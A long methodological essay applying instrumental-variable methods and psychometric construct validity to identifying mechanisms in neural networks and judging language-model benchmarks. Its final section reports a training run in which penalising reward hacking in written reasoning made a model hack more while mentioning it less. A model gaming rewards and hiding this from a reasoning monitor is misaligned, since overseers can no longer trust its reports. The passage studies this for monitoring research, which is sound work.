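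The average effect of a new distribution on accuracy is the average, over all seeds, of a seed's accuracy after training on the new distribution minus its accuracy after training on the old one. If the researcher assigns seeds to the two distributions at random, the difference in average accuracy between the two groups estimates this effect. The same comparison estimates the effect on the share of seeds that learn the general algorithm. Neither estimate measures how much of the gain in accuracy came from the change in mechanism.

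### The training distribution as an instrument

*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows when an assigned variable, called an instrument, can answer that question. One of its examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which Angrist had used to estimate how military service affects earnings. The lottery gave each date of birth a random number, and men with low numbers were more likely to serve. The same four conditions apply to a training experiment.

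| Condition | Draft lottery | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance decides who gets a low number | Chance decides which seeds get the new distribution |
| Relevance | A low number makes service more likely | The new distribution makes the general algorithm more likely |
| Exclusion restriction | The number affects earnings only through service | The distribution affects accuracy only through the mechanism |
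| Monotonicity | Nobody would serve with a high number but not with a low one | No seed learns the general algorithm from the old distribution but not from the new one |

Suppose a new distribution raises the share of seeds with the general algorithm from 20% to 70%, and average accuracy on long inputs from 40% to 80%. If all four conditions hold, the effect of the mechanism is the change in accuracy divided by the change in the share:

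(0.80 − 0.40) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.8

Imbens and Angrist call this the local average treatment effect. It applies only to the seeds whose mechanism the new distribution changes, here half of all seeds. For those seeds, learning the general algorithm instead of the shortcut raises accuracy by 80 percentage points on average. The estimate doesn't cover the 20% of seeds that learn the general algorithm from either distribution or the 30% that learn it from neither.

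The researcher has to determine each network's mechanism without using its accuracy on long inputs, for example by testing it on short separating inputs. If the researcher calls a mechanism "general" just because the network is accurate on long inputs, the estimate will be high by construction.

### When the data also affect accuracy directly

The new distribution might contain longer inputs, and training on them could improve accuracy on long inputs whichever mechanism the network uses. If 10 points of the gain came from the longer inputs, only 30 points came from the mechanism, and its effect is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The original estimate of 0.8 would then be too high because the exclusion restriction was false.

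Assigning the distributions at random doesn't prevent this. Imbens and Angrist stress that random assignment doesn't guarantee the exclusion restriction, and that researchers have to argue for it case by case because they can't test it. Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, argues that the restriction is likely to fail for people whose treatment the instrument doesn't change. The equivalent here is a seed that keeps using the shortcut but becomes more accurate. If practice raised accuracy by 20 points for the half of seeds whose mechanism didn't change, and by nothing for the rest, the average direct effect would again be 10 points.

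A direct effect biases the estimate more when the distribution changes the mechanism in fewer seeds. In the example, each point of direct effect adds two points to the estimate, because the researcher divides by 0.50. If the share had risen by only five points, each point would add 20. Accuracy can't rise by more than 100 points, so if an estimate is above 100 points and chance or mislabelled networks don't explain it, the exclusion restriction or monotonicity has failed. A lower estimate doesn't show that both assumptions hold.

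Broad changes are especially risky. According to the online textbook *Instrumental Variables*, Mellon (2025) reviewed 289 social-science studies that used weather as an instrument and found 194 different variables that earlier work had linked to weather. Weather might affect the outcome through any of these, bypassing the variable of interest. Similarly, replacing a training set with a "higher-quality" one may change length, vocabulary, topic and difficulty together.

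### Separating length from variety in the copying task

Kawata and colleagues' copying experiment has this problem. Shifting the training data towards longer gaps lowers the max-sum ratio, which should favour the induction head, but it also trains the network on longer sequences. The test also differed between networks, because the researchers drew its sequence lengths from each network's training range. This avoided testing networks on unfamiliar lengths, but a network trained on gaps of 3 and 4 was tested only on 11-token sequences, while one trained on gaps from 3 to 15 was tested on sequences of 11 to 33 tokens.

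Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that the standard method can use an instrument with two values to estimate the effect of only one variable. A single change to the gaps therefore can't separate the effects of length and variety. Two comparisons could do so:

| Comparison | Gaps in training | Average gap | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
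| Variety changes | 10 only | 10 | 1 |
| | 8 to 12, equally likely | 10 | 0.24 |
| | 5 to 15, equally likely | 10 | 0.16 |
| Length changes | 4 to 7, probability proportional to gap | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| | 7 to 10, probability proportional to gap | 8.6 | 0.25 |

In the first comparison, every network has trained on gap 10, so all of them can be tested on the same 23-token sequences with unequal gaps, such as 4 and 16. The network trained only on gap 10 has trained the most at this length, so if the other networks do better, the reason can't be more training at the test length.

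In the second comparison, both networks have trained on gap 7, and the researcher can test both on 17-token sequences. A difference in accuracy would show that length matters even when the max-sum ratio stays the same. If the share of networks with an induction head also differs, length may be acting through the mechanism. If accuracy differs but the share doesn't, length probably affects accuracy directly, and the researcher shouldn't use a change in length as an instrument.

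### Training the same seed on both distributions

Monotonicity can fail too. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. If admission depends on several criteria, the official who admits more people overall will probably still reject some applicants whom the other would admit. Likewise, a new training distribution may lead most seeds towards the general algorithm and a few away from it.

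Suppose 60% of seeds gain the general algorithm and become 70 points more accurate, while 10% lose it and become 20 points less accurate. Average accuracy rises by 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the share with the general algorithm rises by 0.50. Dividing the first by the second again gives an estimate of 0.8, which is larger than the effect in either group. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (Noack, 2021) gives a method for checking how much a conclusion depends on the assumed share of "defiers", here the seeds that lose the algorithm, and on how their outcomes differ from those of "compliers", which switch in the expected direction.

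Researchers who study people have to make assumptions about defiers because they never see the same person both with and without the treatment. With neural networks, a researcher can train from the same seed on both distributions and count how many seeds switch in each direction. The table shows two possible results for 100 seeds, both consistent with a rise from 20% to 70%.

| Old distribution | New distribution | Economists' term | If there are no defiers | If the two runs are unrelated |
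|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | Always-taker | 20 | 14 |
| Shortcut | General | Complier | 50 | 56 |
| General | Shortcut | Defier | 0 | 6 |
| Shortcut | Shortcut | Never-taker | 30 | 24 |

In the last column, a seed's mechanism on one distribution gives no information about its mechanism on the other. Six seeds still look like defiers, because 20% of the old runs learn the general algorithm and 30% of the new runs don't.

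This could happen in practice because two runs with the same starting weights diverge from the first batch when their data differ. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight early in training could make otherwise identical runs diverge. They compared the networks' weights, losses and internal representations but did not identify their mechanisms, so it isn't clear how often such small changes alter the mechanism. A researcher can find out by training each seed twice on the old distribution, with a trivial difference between the runs, such as two swapped batches. If 6% of seeds lose the general algorithm in this control, finding 6% in the main experiment is no evidence that the new distribution makes the general algorithm less likely.

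Kwok and colleagues also found that this sensitivity falls quickly as training proceeds, so the two runs should have more in common if they separate later. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested a very small change made about 2% of the way through training. They trained a language model with 124 million weights from eight seeds, four times each. The four runs for each seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows of text in three of the runs.

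By the end, the changed runs were far from their unchanged twins in weight space, at 44% of the typical distance between different seeds. But when Speck and Shepard blended the weights of twins, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did for different seeds. This suggests the twins had stayed in the same low-loss region. Separating the runs after training has begun may therefore give better-matched pairs, but it shows only what the new data do to a partly trained network, whose mechanism may already have settled.

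The same experiment shows that the measured effect of a change can depend on when researchers measure it. Fifty steps after the change, networks that had seen a particular passage predicted it better than networks that had seen a different one, for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage.

Pairing seeds also doesn't help if the intervention on the data changes two things at once. One of Speck and Shepard's passages was about a person mentioned in the training text and another was about an invented person. The first passage was also true, so a difference between their effects could have come from familiarity or from truth.

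### How many environments identify a rule

With data from several distributions, which Peters and colleagues call environments, a researcher can also ask which cues determine the labels. Peters and colleagues rely on the principle that an outcome's relationship to its direct causes stays the same when something else changes, while its relationships to other variables may change.

For example, suppose people label pictures 1 if they show a triangle and 0 if they show a circle, and mislabel 10% of them. Somebody then colours the pictures according to their labels, red for 1 and blue for 0, but uses the wrong colour 5% of the time in the first environment and 20% of the time in the second. Half the pictures show triangles in the first environment, and 80% do in the second.

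| What we know about a picture | Chance of label 1, first environment | Chance of label 1, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 74% |
| It is a triangle | 90% | 90% |
| It is blue | 5% | 42% |
| It is a blue triangle | 32% | 69% |

Only the relationship with shape stays the same (for circles, the chance is 10% in both environments). Peters and colleagues test every set of cues in this way and keep the cues that appear in all the sets that pass. The method cannot identify any cues from a single environment, because there is no second one in which a relationship could change, and even two environments may not be enough. If half the pictures had been triangles in both environments, the chance of label 1 would have been 50% in both, so the empty set of cues would also have passed. We could then rule out colour, but not establish that shape matters.

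The number of environments needed depends on how they differ. For linear relationships with normally distributed noise and no hidden causes, Peters and colleagues proved that one ordinary environment is enough when combined with a separate environment for each variable except the outcome, in which only that variable changes. Two environments are enough if the second randomly disturbs all of these variables at once. In some causal structures, changing one well-chosen cause is also enough. In every case, the new environments may change the outcome only through its causes.

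Even if the data identify the right rule, a network may not learn it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a training objective to encourage the network to learn the right rule. The network has to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The paper's guarantee requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the feature extractor, although two environments were often enough in its experiments.

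Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that for a linear model with unlimited data from each environment, the best solution to the invariant risk minimization objective ignores the unstable features if and only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the model can combine unstable features into one that looks stable. Suppose two shortcut cues have strengths of 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Their sum is 4 in both, so it seems as reliable as a true cause. In a third environment where both strengths are 1, the sum would be 2, which would show that it isn't stable.

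Adding environments helps less if the network is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a network that very nearly satisfies the objective and ignores the shortcut on almost all the training data, but relies on it in environments that differ enough from those in training. They did not show that training would find this network, but because it exists, a good score on the objective can't guarantee a general rule. To rule out such networks, the training environments would have to roughly cover the ones in which people will use the network, and ordinary training might then work just as well.

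The objective can fail even when there are enough environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two binary cues in which two environments are enough to determine which predictors are stable, but the simplified objective that researchers use in practice accepts unstable ones.

Researchers can vary features that are irrelevant to the right answer, for instance by recolouring pictures at random. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) treats such changes as interventions that work somewhat like instruments, and concludes that they reduce the bias from hidden common causes. But this depends on researchers correctly identifying which features are irrelevant.

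### Why an effect may not carry over

An estimate can be correct for the networks in an experiment but wrong for others. Economists call the question of whether a result holds elsewhere external validity. A result may not hold elsewhere partly because stronger and weaker versions of the same data change different seeds. Suppose a stronger version of the new distribution raises the share of seeds with the general algorithm from 70% to 90%, but accuracy only from 80% to 84%. For these additional seeds, the mechanism's effect is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Comparing only the old distribution with the strongest one would give 0.44 / 0.70, or about 0.63, which is wrong both for these seeds and for those the weaker version had already changed. Imbens and Angrist proved that, under their conditions, an estimate from an instrument with several values is a weighted average of the effects at each step, so it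 makes sense to report each one.

A different architecture may change which shortcuts are available. Kawata and colleagues studied networks that receive each token's absolute position, and left other ways of representing position to future work. In their task, the number of steps from the end back to the token to copy is always one more than the length of the gap. A network that represents only distances between tokens could copy from a fixed distance if every training sequence had the same gap, but this shortcut would cause errors in training if the gaps varied at all. A little variety in gap length might therefore be enough for that network, though one that receives absolute positions would need much more.

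Learners also differ in how easily a change in training alters the result. Kwok and colleagues found that networks are more stable when they are wider, shallower or trained with a learning rate that rises more gradually at the start. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, though for some language models further pretraining reduced stability. An amount of new data that changes the mechanism of a small network trained from scratch may therefore not change that of a pretrained model. Before relying on the result for a new learner, a researcher should repeat the experiment on it with several amounts of new data, and with enough seeds to estimate the share of runs that switch mechanism at each amount.

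## Lessons from psychometrics on whether a test measures the mechanism

To estimate how much a mechanism improves accuracy, researchers must know which networks have it. They use a test to find out, but they can't check the test against the mechanism because nobody observes the mechanism directly. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure anxiety and intelligence. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the unobserved property its users claim it measures.

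Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain the idea with an imaginary test. Students' scores on it correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they failed a psychology exam. That is enough to predict sweating, but not to conclude that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat at the same news. So Cronbach and Meehl add that the scores also correlate with how tense other students think the person is (0.45) and with how much electric shocks disrupt the person's thinking (0.55). The scores are almost unrelated to social class and career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

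Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. If predictions from the network hold, including predictions that two things are unrelated, this supports the claim that a test measures the construct.

If a network copies with an induction head, it should also copy correctly when the two gaps are unequal, and changing the filler tokens should make no difference. If a researcher replaces two filler tokens with another trigger and a different token to copy, the network should divide its prediction between the two candidates. If one of these predictions fails, the network may not be using an induction head, or the test may be at fault. For example, a network that has never seen three triggers in a sequence might fail for that reason alone.

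In Cronbach and Meehl's view, a researcher can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct. Claims about mechanisms can sometimes be demonstrated, because candidate mechanisms predict particular outputs and not just correlations. If the four rules for two cues are the only possibilities, testing the network on inputs 10 and 01 rules out all but one. But researchers rarely have a complete list of candidate mechanisms, and without one Cronbach and Meehl's caution applies.

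### Two mechanisms measured by three methods

Two tests can agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different things. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gives an example from a study of attitudes. In interviews, people's attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But when the same people described their bosses using a checklist of traits, their answers correlated at −0.10 with their interview answers about their bosses, so much of the 0.64 probably came from the interview method.

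Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this comparison.

A researcher can make the same comparison with networks that classify coloured shapes. Suppose a few training pictures separate colour from shape, so that networks trained from different seeds rely on each cue to different degrees. The table gives invented percentage scores for four such networks. The conflict test measures how often a network follows each cue when the two disagree. Patching measures how often the answer changes when a researcher swaps the internal values for a cue between runs. The probe score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the cue from the network's internal values.

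| Network | Conflict test: colour | Conflict test: shape | Patching: colour | Patching: shape | Probe: colour | Probe: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 70 | 20 | 60 | 25 | 80 | 79 |
| 3 | 25 | 65 | 30 | 60 | 82 | 81 |
| 4 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 99 | 97 |

The conflict test and patching rank the networks in the same order for each cue, with correlations of at least 0.99. This pattern supports the claim that networks 1 and 2 rely mainly on colour and networks 3 and 4 on shape. (A real study would need many more than four networks.)

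The probe's two scores have a correlation of 0.99 with each other but close to zero with the other methods' scores for the same cue. Perhaps the internal values of networks 1 and 4 are less noisy, which makes any cue easier to read. Someone who ran only the colour probe on network 4 would find that the probe reads colour with 99% accuracy on every repeat, and might wrongly conclude that the network relies on colour. The probe could still be a valid measure of what a network represents, but a network can represent a cue without using it, as in the networks trained on joined digits and photographs.

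The conflict test has a weakness too. A network can't follow both cues on a picture where they disagree, so a high score for colour forces a low one for shape. The negative correlation between those two columns is therefore partly a result of the scoring, and is little evidence about the networks. Cronbach and Meehl recommend checking the mathematics of scoring for similar reasons. They mention empathy tests whose scores turned out to depend on several general attributes of the judge, so the scores could not show skill at reading a particular person.

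Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. If the conflict test and patching use the same drawings, and the triangles in them always cover less area than the circles, sensitivity to area could look like sensitivity to shape in both. Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree, with agreement between nearly identical methods showing reliability and agreement between very different ones showing validity. Repeating the conflict test with new pictures from the same templates adds evidence of reliability, while patching with photographs instead of drawings would add evidence of validity.

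A test has to be reliable before it can show which mechanism a network uses. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying study, repeated circuit searches gave results that barely agreed, so differences between the circuits were weak evidence of different mechanisms.

A test can also fail by giving the same result for two things it should distinguish, as Zhong and colleagues' distance irrelevance does for the Clock and the torus.

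### Building test items from a theory of the process

Correlations between tests don't show how people arrive at their answers. In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson introduced the term "construct representation" for the part of validity that concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge people use to solve test items. Yang and Embretson's *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* describes how to study it. Researchers start with a theory of the steps, change features of the items that should affect particular steps, and see whether performance changes as the theory predicts. In one theory, people solve puzzles about folding a flat pattern into a solid in four steps: they encode the pattern, attach it to the solid, fold it, and confirm the result. If the theory is right, adding folds should make a puzzle harder.

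The sorting networks allow a similar test. If crowding causes the single-stage networks to fail, their errors should increase as more numbers fall close together. Gatmiry and colleagues' lists with runs of consecutive numbers vary in how closely their numbers are spaced. A prediction about how errors grow is less likely to come true by chance than a prediction that the network will fail.

The best example so far is Guo and colleagues' copying network, whose accuracy dropped just where its position counters begin to repeat. A theory that the network is less accurate on long strings could not have predicted where the drop would occur.

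Yang and Embretson describe two general threats to validity, taken from the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something outside the construct. A test of the hierarchical rule that uses only English questions has the first problem if the claim is about grammar in general. A copying test with very long strings may have the second, because a network could use the right procedure and still fail because of the length. Control tasks, which check that the learner can handle each cue or skill on its own, help with the second problem but not the first.

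### Which skills a set of items can reveal

Cognitive diagnosis models use a person's pattern of right and wrong answers to infer which skills the person has. They need a matrix that specifies which skills each item requires. In the simplest version, a person answers an item correctly only if they have all the skills it requires.

Balesni and colleagues' experiment with invented facts fits this form. To answer where Russ's spouse was born without writing out steps, a model must recall who the spouse is and where that person was born, and combine the two facts.

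| Question | Recall first fact | Recall second fact | Combine facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ's spouse? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Where was Hay born? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Where was Russ's spouse born? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A network can have or lack each of the three skills, which gives eight possible profiles. If the network never slips or guesses, the three questions produce only five patterns of answers. A network that can't recall one or both facts fails the last question whether or not it can combine facts. The design therefore shows whether a network can combine facts only if the network passes the first two questions.

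If people never slip or guess, a set of items distinguishes every skill profile exactly when each skill has an item that requires only that skill. When every skill has such an item, the researcher can read a person's profile from the answers to those items. If one skill has none, a person with only that skill and a person with no skills both fail every item that requires any skill.

Unknown error rates make the requirement stricter. Suppose several items require the same skill. The researcher wants to estimate the share of people who have the skill and, for each item, how often people with the skill slip and how often people without it guess correctly. With two items, there are five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four possible answer patterns provide only three independent numbers. With three items, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. At least three items are therefore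 necessary, although having as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

The same reasoning applies to choosing test inputs. A skill profile corresponds to a candidate mechanism, and two profiles that predict the same answers to every item are observationally equivalent. A thousand more questions like the last one in the table would not separate the indistinguishable profiles, just as testing only the input 10 never separates a network that uses only cue 1 from one that computes OR.

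However, the matrix is itself a theory and may be wrong. An item with both facts in the prompt seems to require only combining them, and Balesni and colleagues' models did better than chance on such items. But Shi's patching experiments suggest that newly learned facts fail to combine because the model represents them in an unsuitable form. Combining facts from a prompt may therefore be a different skill from combining facts learned in fine-tuning, and a single column for both would hide the difference.

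The comparison is even weaker when a network uses a shortcut, because a shortcut usually predicts a particular wrong answer, whereas a missing skill predicts only that the answer will be wrong. A closer parallel is DEBUGGY, a 1970s system that Yang and Embretson describe, which represents pupils' misconceptions as incorrect alternatives to the right procedure. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would answer 45 to 52 − 17, instead of 35. The same pupil would get 57 − 12 right, so only the first problem is a separating input. Researchers should therefore write down the answers each candidate mechanism predicts instead of the skills each item requires.

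Systems like DEBUGGY need to include every misconception that pupils might have, so they too depend on a complete list of candidates. More detailed rules don't always help. Yang and Embretson discuss a tutoring program for the programming language LISP whose detailed rules captured 80% of students' errors, but whose diagnoses applied only to very limited situations.

### Whether the mechanism has to exist

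A test could satisfy many predictions in a nomological network without measuring anything real. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper argues that validation should study how the attribute produces the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

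Under this definition, no score can validly measure the Clock if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right that it does not arise in practice. Distance irrelevance could still predict other properties of the networks, and a researcher who followed Cronbach and Meehl might keep using it while revising their interpretation of it.

The two definitions also lead to different judgements about language models. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the causal definition demands too much for broad capabilities such as reasoning. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. Freiesleben prefers nomological networks and points out that they are easier to build for language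 models than for people, because researchers can give the same model any number of tests.

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) gives more weight to Borsboom and colleagues' conditions. Good statistics on a questionnaire don't show what its score measures. For example, a model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety involves a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that language models have these.

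Messick takes a third view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, where he includes the social consequences of using a score in its validity. Freiesleben objects that this makes validity very broad and gives little help in working out what a construct is. Consequences matter for deciding how much evidence to demand before deploying a model, but they don't bear on which mechanism the model uses.

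The causal definition is the better standard for claims about mechanisms. Claiming that a network uses the hierarchical rule means claiming that a certain procedure produces its answers, so evidence that a test score correlates with other scores is incomplete. Freiesleben's objection is also weaker here, since "moves the main verb's auxiliary" is much more definite than "reasons". Researchers can also vary mechanisms deliberately, which psychologists can't do with most attributes. With Gupta and colleagues' networks, which have planted mechanisms, researchers can change the procedure while keeping the task the same, then see whether a test detects the change. The nomological approach is still useful before anyone has a definite mechanism to plant.

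### Validity in language-model benchmarks

Researchers often treat a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as a measure of a general ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Only 53% were supported by any evidence of construct validity, and for only 16% were results compared using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

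About 12% of the benchmarks used only data chosen because they were easy to obtain, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles large numbers.

These counts are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a few misjudged articles could hardly turn 16% into a majority. Schimmack says in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even among psychologists, few have quantified validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular tests are.

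Method effects can be very large in language models. Lin describes a study of GPT models' answers to moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the apparent preferences. In other studies, trivial changes to prompts shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A test of which of two rules a language model follows therefore needs several formats, since a preference for one label could look like a preference for one rule.

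Agreement between benchmarks can mislead too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores often just reflect model size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so their scores rise together even if the benchmarks test different abilities. Kearns's alternative is a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores that also contain measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a statistical model that used size trends but ignored measurement error.

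The same problem could affect the comparison of conflict tests, patching and probes. If the networks differed in size, larger ones might score higher on every method for reasons unrelated to colour or shape. Using networks that differ only in their seeds avoids this.

### When training changes the indicator

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of how the model reached its answer. The written steps are a valid measure only if they reflect the process that produces the answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained a network on unrelated solutions and showed that the steps need not reflect that process.

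Training can also weaken a connection that was once fairly good. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, according to the report as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

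The solutions themselves showed the opposite trend, with features associated with hacking becoming 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number not mentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46.

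In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning, and not training in general, caused the drop. But it comes from one small run and one comparison, and the features of the solutions are only an indicator, since an honest solution may sometimes share them.

Cronbach and Meehl describe the same effect in schools. If coaching improves pupils' intelligence test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Google could detect the effect only because it had a second measure that did not depend on the written reasoning.

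Researchers can cause a milder version of this problem without training on the indicator. Suppose a researcher tries 20 training mixtures and keeps the network that scores highest on a conflict test. That network may have the general algorithm, or it may have scored well because of some quirk of the test pictures. The researcher can't tell which from the score, and so needs to test the network again with a method that wasn't used to select it.
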